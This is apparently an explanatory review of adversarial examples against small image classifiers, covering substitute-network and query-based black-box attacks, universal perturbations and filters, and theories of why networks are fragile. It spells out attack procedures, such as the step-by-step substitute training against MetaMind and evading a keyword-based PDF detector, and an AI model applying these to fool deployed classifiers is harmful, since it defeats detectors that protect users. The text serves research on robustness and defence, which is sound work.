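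The best attack on the linear detector adds the keyword that counts most strongly towards "harmless", usually /Linearized, until its count reaches the cap of 100, and then moves on to the next. With at most 50 additions, the attacker often needs only one keyword. A rough copy of the detector was enough because a surrogate trained on 100 files can find a good one. The attacker in this experiment also had files from the same collection as the target's training data and knew exactly which keywords to count, advantages that a real attacker might lack.

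### Why researchers assume that designs leak

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. Security researchers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and apply it well beyond ciphers.

An enemy can learn a system's design by capturing equipment, bribing staff, or buying a device and taking it apart. The more people use the system, the more chances its design has to leak, and once it does, the owner must replace the whole system. A leaked key is a much smaller problem because the users can choose another. The same risks apply to a small network inside a phone or a camera, since anyone who buys the device also gets the weights in some form.

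*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning, advising anyone who tests a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

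Testing against a white-box attacker also covers black-box attacks in principle, because someone who has the weights can run every attack that doesn't need them. A network that resists the best white-box attack will therefore resist black-box attacks too, but resisting black-box attacks doesn't imply resisting white-box ones. In practice, passing a white-box test doesn't guarantee either kind of resistance, because the tester may not have used the best attack.

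Secrecy may still be useful. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes between relying on secrecy as the main protection, which it considers risky, and using it as one measure among several. It adds that opacity tends to weaken designs indirectly over time. Experiments are needed to measure how much secrecy protects a network.

### Training a substitute

An attacker who can't obtain the target network can train another one to imitate it. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that this works even when the target returns only labels. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

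1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
4. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label that the target gave. Move every pixel by a small step, such as 0.1, according to the sign of its gradient, and add the new image to the collection.
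5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times. The collection doubles each time.
6. Run FGSM on the finished substitute, and send the resulting images to the target.

Step 4 keeps the number of queries down by producing images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly. The target's labels for these images reveal the most about where one class ends and another begins. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

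For a realistic test, the researchers used MetaMind, a company that trained networks for customers online. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later MetaMind gave them access to a network that it said was 94.97 per cent accurate. They did not know the network's architecture, its weights or how MetaMind had trained it. They ran the attack twice, starting once from 150 MNIST test images and once from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad.

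After six rounds the two substitutes classified only 81 and 67 per cent of test digits correctly, but the attack still worked. With ε = 0.3, the MetaMind network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images computed on the first substitute and 78.72 per cent of those computed on the second. The attack that started from hand-drawn digits took about 6,400 queries. The attacker saw only the target's labels, although Vassilev and colleagues describe substitute attacks of this kind as using the target's scores.

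The same approach, with logistic regression as the substitute, worked on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained. Amazon's misclassified 96.19 per cent of the altered inputs, and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same figures and reports that 800 queries were enough.

The MetaMind result is less general than it may look. The target network's 5 per cent error rate is poor for digit recognition, and a more accurate network might have been harder to fool. The attack also allowed large changes to each pixel. Images with ε = 0.25 fooled a second target, which the researchers trained themselves, only 22 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.5 they fooled it 85 per cent of the time, but changes that large can turn any digit into uniform grey.

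That second target also shows roughly how much knowing the architecture helps. Papernot and colleagues tried nine substitutes at ε = 0.4. The one with the target's own architecture had the highest success rate, 76 per cent, while the others ranged from 43 to 66 per cent. They conclude that the choice of architecture has a limited effect. That seems to understate the effect a little, since the other architectures lowered the success rate by 10 to 33 percentage points. An attacker can reduce this drop by training several substitutes and keeping the one that works best.

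### How well examples transfer

Substitute attacks depend on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example computed on one network also fools another. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) contains the first measurements of transfer on small networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into halves A and B and trained three networks with two hidden layers each. They trained one network with layers of 100 and 100 units and another with 123 and 456 on half A, and a third with 100 and 100 on half B.

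For each network, the researchers computed the smallest changes that made it misclassify every test image. The typical change per pixel (the square root of the average squared change) was about 0.06. They tested the altered images on the other two networks, then enlarged the same changes to a typical size of 0.1 and tested again.

| Network used to compute the examples | Network attacked | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
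|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100, half A | 123–456, half A | 26% | 98% |
| 123–456, half A | 100–100, half A | 6% | 96% |
| 100–100, half A | 100–100, half B | 6% | 43% |
| 123–456, half A | 100–100, half B | 5% | 22% |
| 100–100, half B | 100–100, half A | 8% | 27% |
| 100–100, half B | 123–456, half A | 8% | 50% |

Random noise of either size caused error rates of only 2 to 3 per cent, about the same as on unaltered images. The smallest changes transferred badly because each one stops just past the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. A larger change in the same direction usually crosses both boundaries, so an attacker without the weights can compensate by increasing the change, although how much larger it must be depends on the two networks.

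The table also suggests that knowing the training data helps an attacker more than knowing the architecture. At 0.1, examples transferred almost perfectly between networks with different layers trained on the same data, but succeeded only 27 or 43 per cent of the time between networks with identical layers trained on different data. Three networks are too few to establish this as a rule.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In another of the study's comparisons, the smallest changes that fooled a lightly regularised linear classifier fooled networks with two hidden layers only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The smallest changes that fooled those networks fooled the linear classifier 29 and 38 per cent of the time, though it also misread about 7 per cent of the unaltered images.

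*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* measured transfer between a standard maxout network and one that had undergone adversarial training, which means that it had practised on adversarial examples computed against itself. With FGSM at ε = 0.25, the error rates were:

| Examples computed on | Error of the standard network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
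| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Without the standard network's weights, the attacker's success rate fell by more than half, but the network still misclassified two images in five. Oddly, examples computed on the standard network fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. This couldn't happen if FGSM always found the most damaging change, so the white-box figure of 17.9 per cent must understate how vulnerable the adversarially trained network was.

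*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also describes a test with twelve maxout networks that gave a joint answer. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. Examples computed on all twelve produced an error rate of 91.1 per cent, and examples computed on just one produced 87.9 per cent. Knowing the other eleven sets of weights therefore helped the attacker very little. The known network contributed to the joint answer, which made the attack slightly more effective.

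Different networks also tend to make the same mistake. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misread an image made to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and his co-authors take this as evidence that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. But a radial-basis-function network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3 per cent of such cases, and they accept that their explanation doesn't cover every shared mistake. Another explanation starts from superposition, the way networks pack overlapping features into a layer.

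Owners can reduce the transfer of adversarial examples without hiding anything. According to Mądry and colleagues, fewer examples transfer between larger networks, and fewer still between networks trained against a strong attack such as PGD.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target returns scores as well as labels, the attacker doesn't need a substitute. They can raise one pixel slightly, lower it slightly, and see how the score changes. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, give the standard formula, in which s is the score, β is a small step and eⱼ changes pixel j alone:

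∂s/∂xⱼ ≈ [s(x + βeⱼ) − s(x − βeⱼ)] / 2β

In the tiny ReLU network from the previous section, for example, at the input (0.6, 0.4) with β = 0.01, raising x₁ gives z = 0.49 and lowering it gives 0.51, so the estimated gradient for x₁ is −0.02/0.02 = −1. Raising and lowering x₂ gives 0.53 and 0.47, so the estimate for x₂ is 3. With four queries, the attacker has recovered the exact gradient, (−1, 3), without access to the weights. If the service returned a probability instead of z, the sizes would differ but the signs would be the same, and FGSM uses only the signs.

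An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so one gradient takes 1,568 queries, and PGD with 40 steps would take 62,720 for a single image. Later methods use fewer queries, for instance by estimating the gradient from random changes to many pixels at once. Vassilev and colleagues say recent attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries per image.

Some of these methods work with labels alone. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and takes random steps along the edge of the wrong class, gradually moving closer to the original image. It keeps a step only if the target's answer is still wrong. Later versions use the labels near the edge to estimate the best direction.

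Query attacks work from the target's own outputs, so they don't lose accuracy in transfer. But they need new queries for every image, while a substitute needs them only for training. Papernot and colleagues computed 10,000 altered digits on a substitute that had taken about 6,400 queries to train. A query attack that used 1,000 queries per image would need ten million for the same number of images, and a service that charges for queries or looks for unusual traffic could well notice.

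### One change for many inputs

Attackers don't always need to compute a new change for each image. With a two-class linear classifier, the best change is the same for every image of a 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his colleagues found that networks with hidden layers have "universal perturbations", single changes that cause errors on most images.

To build a single change that fools the network on many images, the attacker adds the current change to each image in a sample. If the network still classifies an image correctly, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that fools it, adds this to the total, and reduces the total if it exceeds the size limit. The attacker repeats this until the change works on most of the sample. Vassilev and colleagues report that the finished change often works on other architectures too. The attacker can therefore do all the computing on a substitute network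 and later add the same change to images they have had no time to study.

Warnecke and Rieck replaced the fixed pattern with a rule, an adversarial image filter made of a 3 by 3 grid of numbers for each colour channel. To alter a pixel, the attacker multiplies it and its eight neighbours by the corresponding numbers in the grid and adds the products to the pixel. This single convolution requires no gradient or queries during the attack.

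The attacker needs gradients beforehand to find the filter's entries. Warnecke and Rieck had full access to a network and trained each filter on 100 to 3,000 photographs. One filter they print has entries that nearly cancel out, so it hardly changes areas of even colour and mostly affects edges and textured areas.

The researchers tested the filters on three large networks that classify ImageNet photographs, but on no small ones. The exact success rate of the 3-by-3 filters is unclear, because the abstract gives 30 to 80 per cent and the introduction gives 45 to 94 per cent. At the main setting, the filters typically changed each value in the image by a tenth of the full range, and the researchers could see some blurring. When a filter trained on one network was used on another, it was 69 to 102 per cent as successful as a filter trained on that second network. With changes about a third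 as large, the range was 50 to 102 per cent.

They also tried a standard edge-detection filter, which requires no access to any network. It did no better overall than random noise of the same strength, so the success of the trained filters seems to come from what the attacker learned about a network beforehand. Warnecke and Rieck say that a simple filter "cannot compete with sophisticated optimization strategies", and they offer it as a lower bound on what an untargeted attack can achieve. Its advantage is that an attacker can apply it quickly to any number of images, with very little computation.

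### How much secrecy raises the cost

An attacker who can query a small classifier but cannot see its weights must make between several hundred and several thousand queries, train one more small network, and change the input more than an attacker who has the weights. The larger change is the most serious of these disadvantages. In the 2013 experiment, small changes that always worked on one network worked on others between 5 and 26 per cent of the time. An attacker who must keep the change very small, or who has only one attempt, is much worse off without the weights. The same is probably true of an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer, since nearly all the success rates above are for causing any error.

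Weights also make a poor secret by the two conditions in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. An attacker can't easily extract their exact values through queries, but can build a good enough imitation of the network. The owner can replace the weights by retraining the network, but old adversarial examples will often fool the new one, as the test with twelve maxout networks suggests. New training data would help more, if the owner has any.

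Limiting the number of queries would stop most attacks that estimate gradients. It wouldn't stop an attacker who can collect and label similar data, as the PDF experiment showed. Anyone can download such data for handwritten digits. Secrecy should give more protection where the training data is rare or where outsiders don't know how the system turns its inputs into numbers.

Some attackers don't need any of these techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using optimisation.

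## Why random and trained small networks are sensitive to small changes

All the attacks described so far work because almost any image can be changed slightly in a way that alters the network's answer. Mathematicians have proposed three explanations. The first is that networks with random weights, the starting point for training, behave almost linearly. The second is that training may then produce fragile weights even when robust ones would fit the data equally well. The third is that in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly every point may lie close to a decision boundary, for any classifier. Theorems support each explanation, but their assumptions exclude most networks that people use.

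### Distances in a random network

A network with random weights has not been trained, so any sensitivity must come from its structure. In the theorems below, the network has a single output, whose sign gives the class. There are no correct labels, so fooling the network means flipping the sign of its output.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with d random weights and no bias. As before, the distance from an image x to the boundary is the size of the logit divided by the length of the list of weights, |z|/‖w‖. With random weights, the products of weights and pixels are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, so the logit is typically only about ‖w‖ · ‖x‖/√d. That puts the boundary at a distance of about

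‖x‖/√d

For an MNIST digit, √d is 28, so the change needs to be only about 3.6 per cent as long as the image. A digit equivalent to 100 full-strength pixels has length 10, so the change has length 0.36, or about 0.013 per pixel when spread evenly. The figure is 1.8 per cent for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.26 per cent for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Daniely and Schacham proved in 2020 that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples at about the same distance, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof covers fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. They also proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, finds these examples.

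Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one large step is enough. Their network has k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

Here wⱼ is the random list of weights into unit j, aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the unit's nonlinear function. For an image of length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, so a step of length about 1 along the gradient should flip the output's sign if the gradient doesn't change much on the way. When ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d over that distance, ignoring constants and logarithms.

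A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, where the unit switches on or off, but a rough calculation shows that the network's gradient can stay roughly the same across many small linear regions. With 784 inputs, a step of length 1 from an image of length 28 switches about 1 per cent of the hidden units. In a network with 50,000 hidden units, that step would cross more than 500 borders between regions, yet the gradient would shift by only about 15 per cent of its length.

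The ReLU proof by Bubeck and colleagues requires more hidden units than inputs, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of d, while Daniely and Schacham's requires far fewer. Neither covers a typical small network, with perhaps 500 hidden units and 784 inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) fills this gap and extends the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is exponentially wider than another. This proof also shows that the network is almost linear around the image. The proof depends heavily on the narrowest layers, because the effect of any change to the image has to pass through them.

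The bound on the size of the change grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently deep random network computes an almost constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives nearly every input the same answer.

These theorems are about very large networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer, counting the input, has at least (Cℓ log m)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, m is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer, C = 1 and m = 784, this number has nearly 200 digits. Exponents like this usually come from loose estimates in the proof, and networks of ordinary size may well behave the same way, although the theorem doesn't establish this.

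### The proof for convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same weights at every position. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that random convolutional networks, including those with ReLU units, also have adversarial examples. The argument is simplest for S-shaped activation functions that are symmetric about zero. Reversing the sign of every input then reverses the sign of the output, so positive and negative outputs are equally common. In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to any set that takes up half the space, so nearly every image is close to one with the opposite answer. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that image.

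Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supplied a method, a single step along the gradient, and reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√d. Their proof relies on three facts, each of which holds with high probability when the inputs lie between −1 and 1:

1. The size of the output at x is at most some constant a.
2. The length of the gradient at x is at least some constant C.
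3. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

The second and third facts imply that the gradient has length at least C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout this neighbourhood. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. For example, if a is 1 and C is 0.5, the gradient has length at least 1/3 everywhere within a distance of 4, and following it that far changes the output by at least 1.33. This argument assumes that the attacker follows the gradient continuously, and a more technical version covers the single step.

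The third fact is the hardest to prove. Daniely and Mehalel show that no single entry of the gradient is large when the image has many positions, and that no layer can stretch a signal by more than a constant factor. They show the latter by splitting the image into wave patterns, which a convolutional layer processes separately, and bounding how much the layer stretches each one.

The distance 2a/C doesn't grow with the size of the image, which is where ‖x‖/√d comes from. If most of the d inputs are close to 1 or −1, the image has a length of about √d, so a move of length 4 is 14 per cent of that length for 784 inputs and 1 per cent for 150,528. Most pixels in MNIST digits are zero on the usual scale, so their length is well below √d. For a digit of length 10, the same move would be 40 per cent of its length.

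The theorem excludes ReLU because the proof needs an activation function without corners. It allows smooth approximations to ReLU, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU itself. The proof also needs the number of channels (values per position) to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions. A grey-scale image of a digit has one channel however many pixels it has, so the theorem probably doesn't cover a network like LeNet.

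A more basic limit of all these results is that trained networks aren't random. On a trained network with two hidden layers, DeepFool's average change is 11 per cent, about three times the typical distance for a random linear classifier. The comparison is rough, because the trained network has ten classes and the linear classifier has two, but it suggests that training moves the boundary further from the data. The theorems on random weights can't explain why training doesn't move it much further.

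### How training can favour fragile weights

A network usually has many settings of its weights that classify all the training examples correctly. Training reaches only some of these settings, although the loss has no explicit term that selects them. Researchers call this implicit bias. It is one reason networks with more weights than training examples can still do well on new data.

For two-layer ReLU networks (those with one hidden layer) and two classes, theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the bias. Once such a network gets every training example right, doubling all its weights and biases quadruples its outputs and lowers the loss. Under gradient flow the weights therefore keep growing, and only their proportions settle. The theorems show that these proportions approach a candidate solution to the following problem:

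minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, N(xᵢ) is the output on example i, and yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the example's class. A candidate satisfies the KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a minimum, but may not be the actual minimum.

Small weights protect a linear classifier against small changes to its input, because the input's distance to the boundary is |z|/‖w‖. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that this reasoning fails once there is a hidden layer.

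Their simplest case has as many training examples as input dimensions. With 784 dimensions, example i has the value 28 at position i and zeros elsewhere. Half of the examples belong to each class. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per example and output the correct label, exactly 1 or −1, for every example.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from input j to unit j | 0.071 | 0.036 |
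| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
| Length of change that flips the answer | at least 14 | 2.83 is enough |

An attacker can target a positive example by adding 0.143 to each of the 392 inputs that belong to negative examples. In the fragile network, the units for those inputs are exactly at zero, so any increase switches them on. Each unit then contributes −0.005 to the output, and together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1. In the robust network, the same change raises those units from −1 to about −0.99, so they stay off and the output is still 1. The negative biases protect the robust network, but they also add to the sum that training tends to keep small.

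Vardi and colleagues then prove that every candidate solution is fragile if the training examples are nearly at right angles to each other and both classes have a reasonable share of them. This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights. A robust network also exists for the same data if there is at least one hidden unit per example.

The theorem applies only to data sets with very few examples. For a network with 784 inputs and examples at right angles to each other, the limit is 261, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images, many of which overlap heavily. An extension applies this limit only to the examples that the network classifies with the smallest margin, but it is hard to know in advance how many there will be.

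Experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on up to about 30,000 random examples, each with 100 to 1,000 input values. A single change, much smaller than the examples, flipped the answer on every example near the smallest margin, which included at least 92 per cent of them. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

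However, the labels in these experiments were random too, so there was nothing to learn except the training examples. The researchers also continued training until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice.

### Clustered data and a single change for every input

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses one of these weaknesses with a proof about new inputs. The researchers assume the data form k clusters, each belonging entirely to one of the two classes. The cluster centres all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The points in each cluster scatter around its centre in a bell-shaped distribution. Clusters of different classes are therefore far apart. The researchers chose such data because if opposite classes were close together, no network could be robust, and the training method couldn't be blamed for the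 lack of robustness.

On this data, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But a change of length about √(d/k) flips its answer on nearly all inputs if each class has a fixed share of the clusters. A robust network with one hidden unit per cluster also exists, and fooling it takes a change longer than √d/8. In one version of the setting with tight clusters, copying the label of the nearest training example would be both accurate and robust.

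The robust and trained networks differ in how many clusters affect the output near a given input. In the robust network, only the unit for the input's own cluster is on, so the attacker can make progress in only one direction. The trained network responds to all k directions at once. Moving a small distance s along each of them makes a total change of only s√k, because the directions are nearly at right angles, but the effects on the output add up to k times the effect of one. An attacker gets the same kind of advantage by changing all 784 pixels of a digit slightly in the right directions.

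The attacker builds a universal perturbation by adding up the centres of the positive clusters, subtracting the centres of the negative ones, and scaling the result. Subtracting this perturbation from a positive input or adding it to a negative one flips the network's output. Building it doesn't require the particular input or the network's weights, so the same perturbation works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from the data.

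This could explain transfer and the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. It also fits Szegedy and colleagues' small comparison of digit networks, in which sharing the training data helped an attacker more than sharing the architecture. Bubeck and colleagues note that a ReLU network with random weights also has a direction that works for many inputs, Σ aⱼwⱼ, but here the attacker needs the weights to compute it.

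Digits probably don't resemble such clusters closely enough. The theorem's condition limits the number of clusters and how much they overlap. With 784 inputs, it fails for any number of clusters if the scatter is as wide as the theorem ever allows. If each cluster's points lie within about 1 of a centre of length 28, and the centres are exactly at right angles, the condition allows two clusters. Ten clusters would need roughly 3,400 inputs. Real digits vary much more than this, and different digits share many inked pixels.

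Gradient flow does not always lead to fragile networks either. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a paper that claims the opposite in its title, *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*. GMMs, or Gaussian mixture models, describe clustered data of the same general kind. Work on implicit bias therefore shows that ordinary training can cause fragility, but how often it does depends on details of the data and the network that existing theorems have only begun to cover.

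### The argument from high-dimensional geometry

Vardi, Frei and their colleagues prove that robust networks exist for the data they study, so a better training method could in principle find them. According to other theorems, for some kinds of data no classifier can be robust, however it is trained. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trace this line of argument to Gilmer and colleagues, who considered data lying on concentric spheres in many dimensions.

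In many dimensions, nearly all points on a sphere are close to any set that isn't extremely small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Suppose that images are spread evenly over a sphere in 784 dimensions and that a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of it. Wherever the errors are, at least half of all points on the sphere lie within a distance of 8.3 per cent of the radius from an error. Cutting the error rate to 0.01 per cent raises that distance to only 13 per cent of the radius.

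Shafahi and colleagues made a similar argument for images, which doesn't require the classifier to make any mistakes on unaltered inputs. In outline, it has four premises:

1. Each image is a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. The classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to the class in question. With more than two classes, this is usually true.
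3. Nearly all of the cube lies close to any set that fills at least half of it. The part further away than ε has a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
4. The images of the class are not too crowded. Their density is nowhere more than U times what it would be if they filled the cube evenly.

By the second premise, the points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill more than half of the cube. By the third, nearly everything is close to them. The fourth ensures that the images of the class can't all be hiding in the small part that isn't. An image of this class is therefore either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

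1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

When U is 1 and ε is 1, this is 99.3 per cent. The figure doesn't depend on n, so the more values an image has, the less each one needs to change. A distance of 1 means changing each value by 0.036 in an image with 784 values, and by 0.0026 in one with 150,528.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the fourth. Almost every point in the cube looks like television static, and recognisable digits or photographs occupy a tiny part of it. If they are crowded into that part, U is enormous and the formula guarantees nothing. Pal and colleagues made this objection precise. They call a class "concentrated" (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised") if nearly all of its images fit into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated,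 and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

### Testing the geometry on real images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation with photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They shrank each picture to several sizes to vary the number of pixels without changing the subject. For each class, they measured the volume of the smallest box containing all the images and expressed it as e^(−λn). A positive λ that doesn't shrink as n grows is a sign of localisation.

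| Images | Average λ at 32 × 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 × 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the average box for a class of seeds has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For classes this concentrated, the formula from Shafahi and colleagues guarantees an adversarial example only if the attacker may change each value by at least about half of the full range, which no classifier could withstand.

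The measurements probably exaggerate the crowding. The researchers needed at least 30,000 images per class to compute a volume, and they produced them by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. Variants of one photograph are likely to be more alike than new photographs. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the formula to be useful for the changes that fool real networks, and the copying seems unlikely to account for a difference that large.

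The objection invalidates the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are avoidable, because nobody has established that real classes are also far enough apart. The researchers therefore attacked networks at four image sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained four designs in the ordinary way and with each of three defences, which made 192 networks across the three sets of pictures. All four designs are far larger than the small networks discussed here and start from networks already trained on other images.

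The researchers measured how large a change was needed to fool each network on 90 per cent of the pictures it had classified correctly. They used the change's mean squared error, which is the average of the squared changes to each value in the picture. For the most robust network at each picture size, this figure fell from the smallest pictures to the largest by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated ones. Changes of the same strength per pixel therefore fooled these networks more easily on larger pictures.

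On the food pictures, the mean squared error fell from 0.000316 to 0.0000568, but the number of values rose from 12,288 to 480,000, so the total ℓ₂ distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. If a fixed total distance had been enough at every size, as the theorems on random networks and evenly spread images suggest, the mean squared error would have fallen by a factor of 39. The experiments support the predicted direction, but the effect is weaker than the theorems suggest.

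Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to targeted attacks. Under similar premises, the extra change needed to reach a chosen wrong class, rather than just any wrong class, becomes negligible as n grows. The same crowding of real images undermines this proof, but the experiments again went in the predicted direction. Targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as the images got larger.

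The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of images or from the design of the networks. One of their four designs resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so the network always receives the same number of values. On the food pictures, the mean squared error needed to fool the undefended version of this design still fell by a factor of 6.5. The number of values the attacker controls may therefore matter more than the number the network receives.

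## Explanations from the features a network learns

Other researchers explain adversarial examples by the patterns that a network learns to use, whereas the theorems about random weights and high-dimensional geometry do not depend on what the images depict. Some argue that images contain faint patterns that do indicate the right class but that an attacker can easily reverse. Others argue that a network stores more patterns than it can keep separate, so changing one affects how it processes the rest.

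### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, their definitions are:

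- A feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average over the data.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero.

Suppose that each pixel in a 28 by 28 image is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see the difference between the classes in a single image. But averaging all 784 pixels cancels most of the random variation, leaving a standard deviation of 0.2/28 = 0.007, so a classifier that uses average brightness is right 92 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 towards the other class reduces this to 8 per cent. Average brightness is therefore a useful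 feature, but a non-robust one against shifts of that size.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks therefore come to rely on non-robust features, and that the resulting errors surprise most people only because human vision doesn't use those features.

They also analyse two bell-shaped clusters of data, one for each class. For example, let the clusters have centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Each point's two numbers are equally useful on their own. The most accurate classifier gives the second number ten times the weight of the first and is right 92 per cent of the time, but a change of length 0.2 moves the centre of a cluster to the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84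 per cent of the time, and moving a centre to the boundary takes a change of length 1. The more robust classifier is less accurate here, but this isn't always so. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which one classifier is perfectly accurate and robust, although ordinary training finds a fragile one.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which those features would be the only reliable guide to the label:

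1. They trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and made a slight change that caused the network to answer with that class.
3. They gave the changed photograph the target class as its label, so a picture that people saw as a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

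If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time. When the researchers chose the target classes at random, the new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time. A network trained on the original photographs was right 95.3 per cent of the time.

A weakness of this version is that a targeted attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature, such as a hint of a cat's outline, and the new network might learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy in a random-label experiment.

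Another version closes the loophole by always using the same target for a given class, so that, say, every dog gets the label "cat". A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would then call ordinary dogs cats. The network trained on these labels still got 43.7 per cent of unaltered photographs right, so it must have learned much of what it knew from the slight changes.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested instead that the new network simply copies the old one through the labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. They accept that it copies features. For example, if the old network has learned that a green background suggests a frog, the new one can learn this from the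 old one's mistakes. But copying a feature improves accuracy on new photographs only if the feature is useful, which is what they set out to show.

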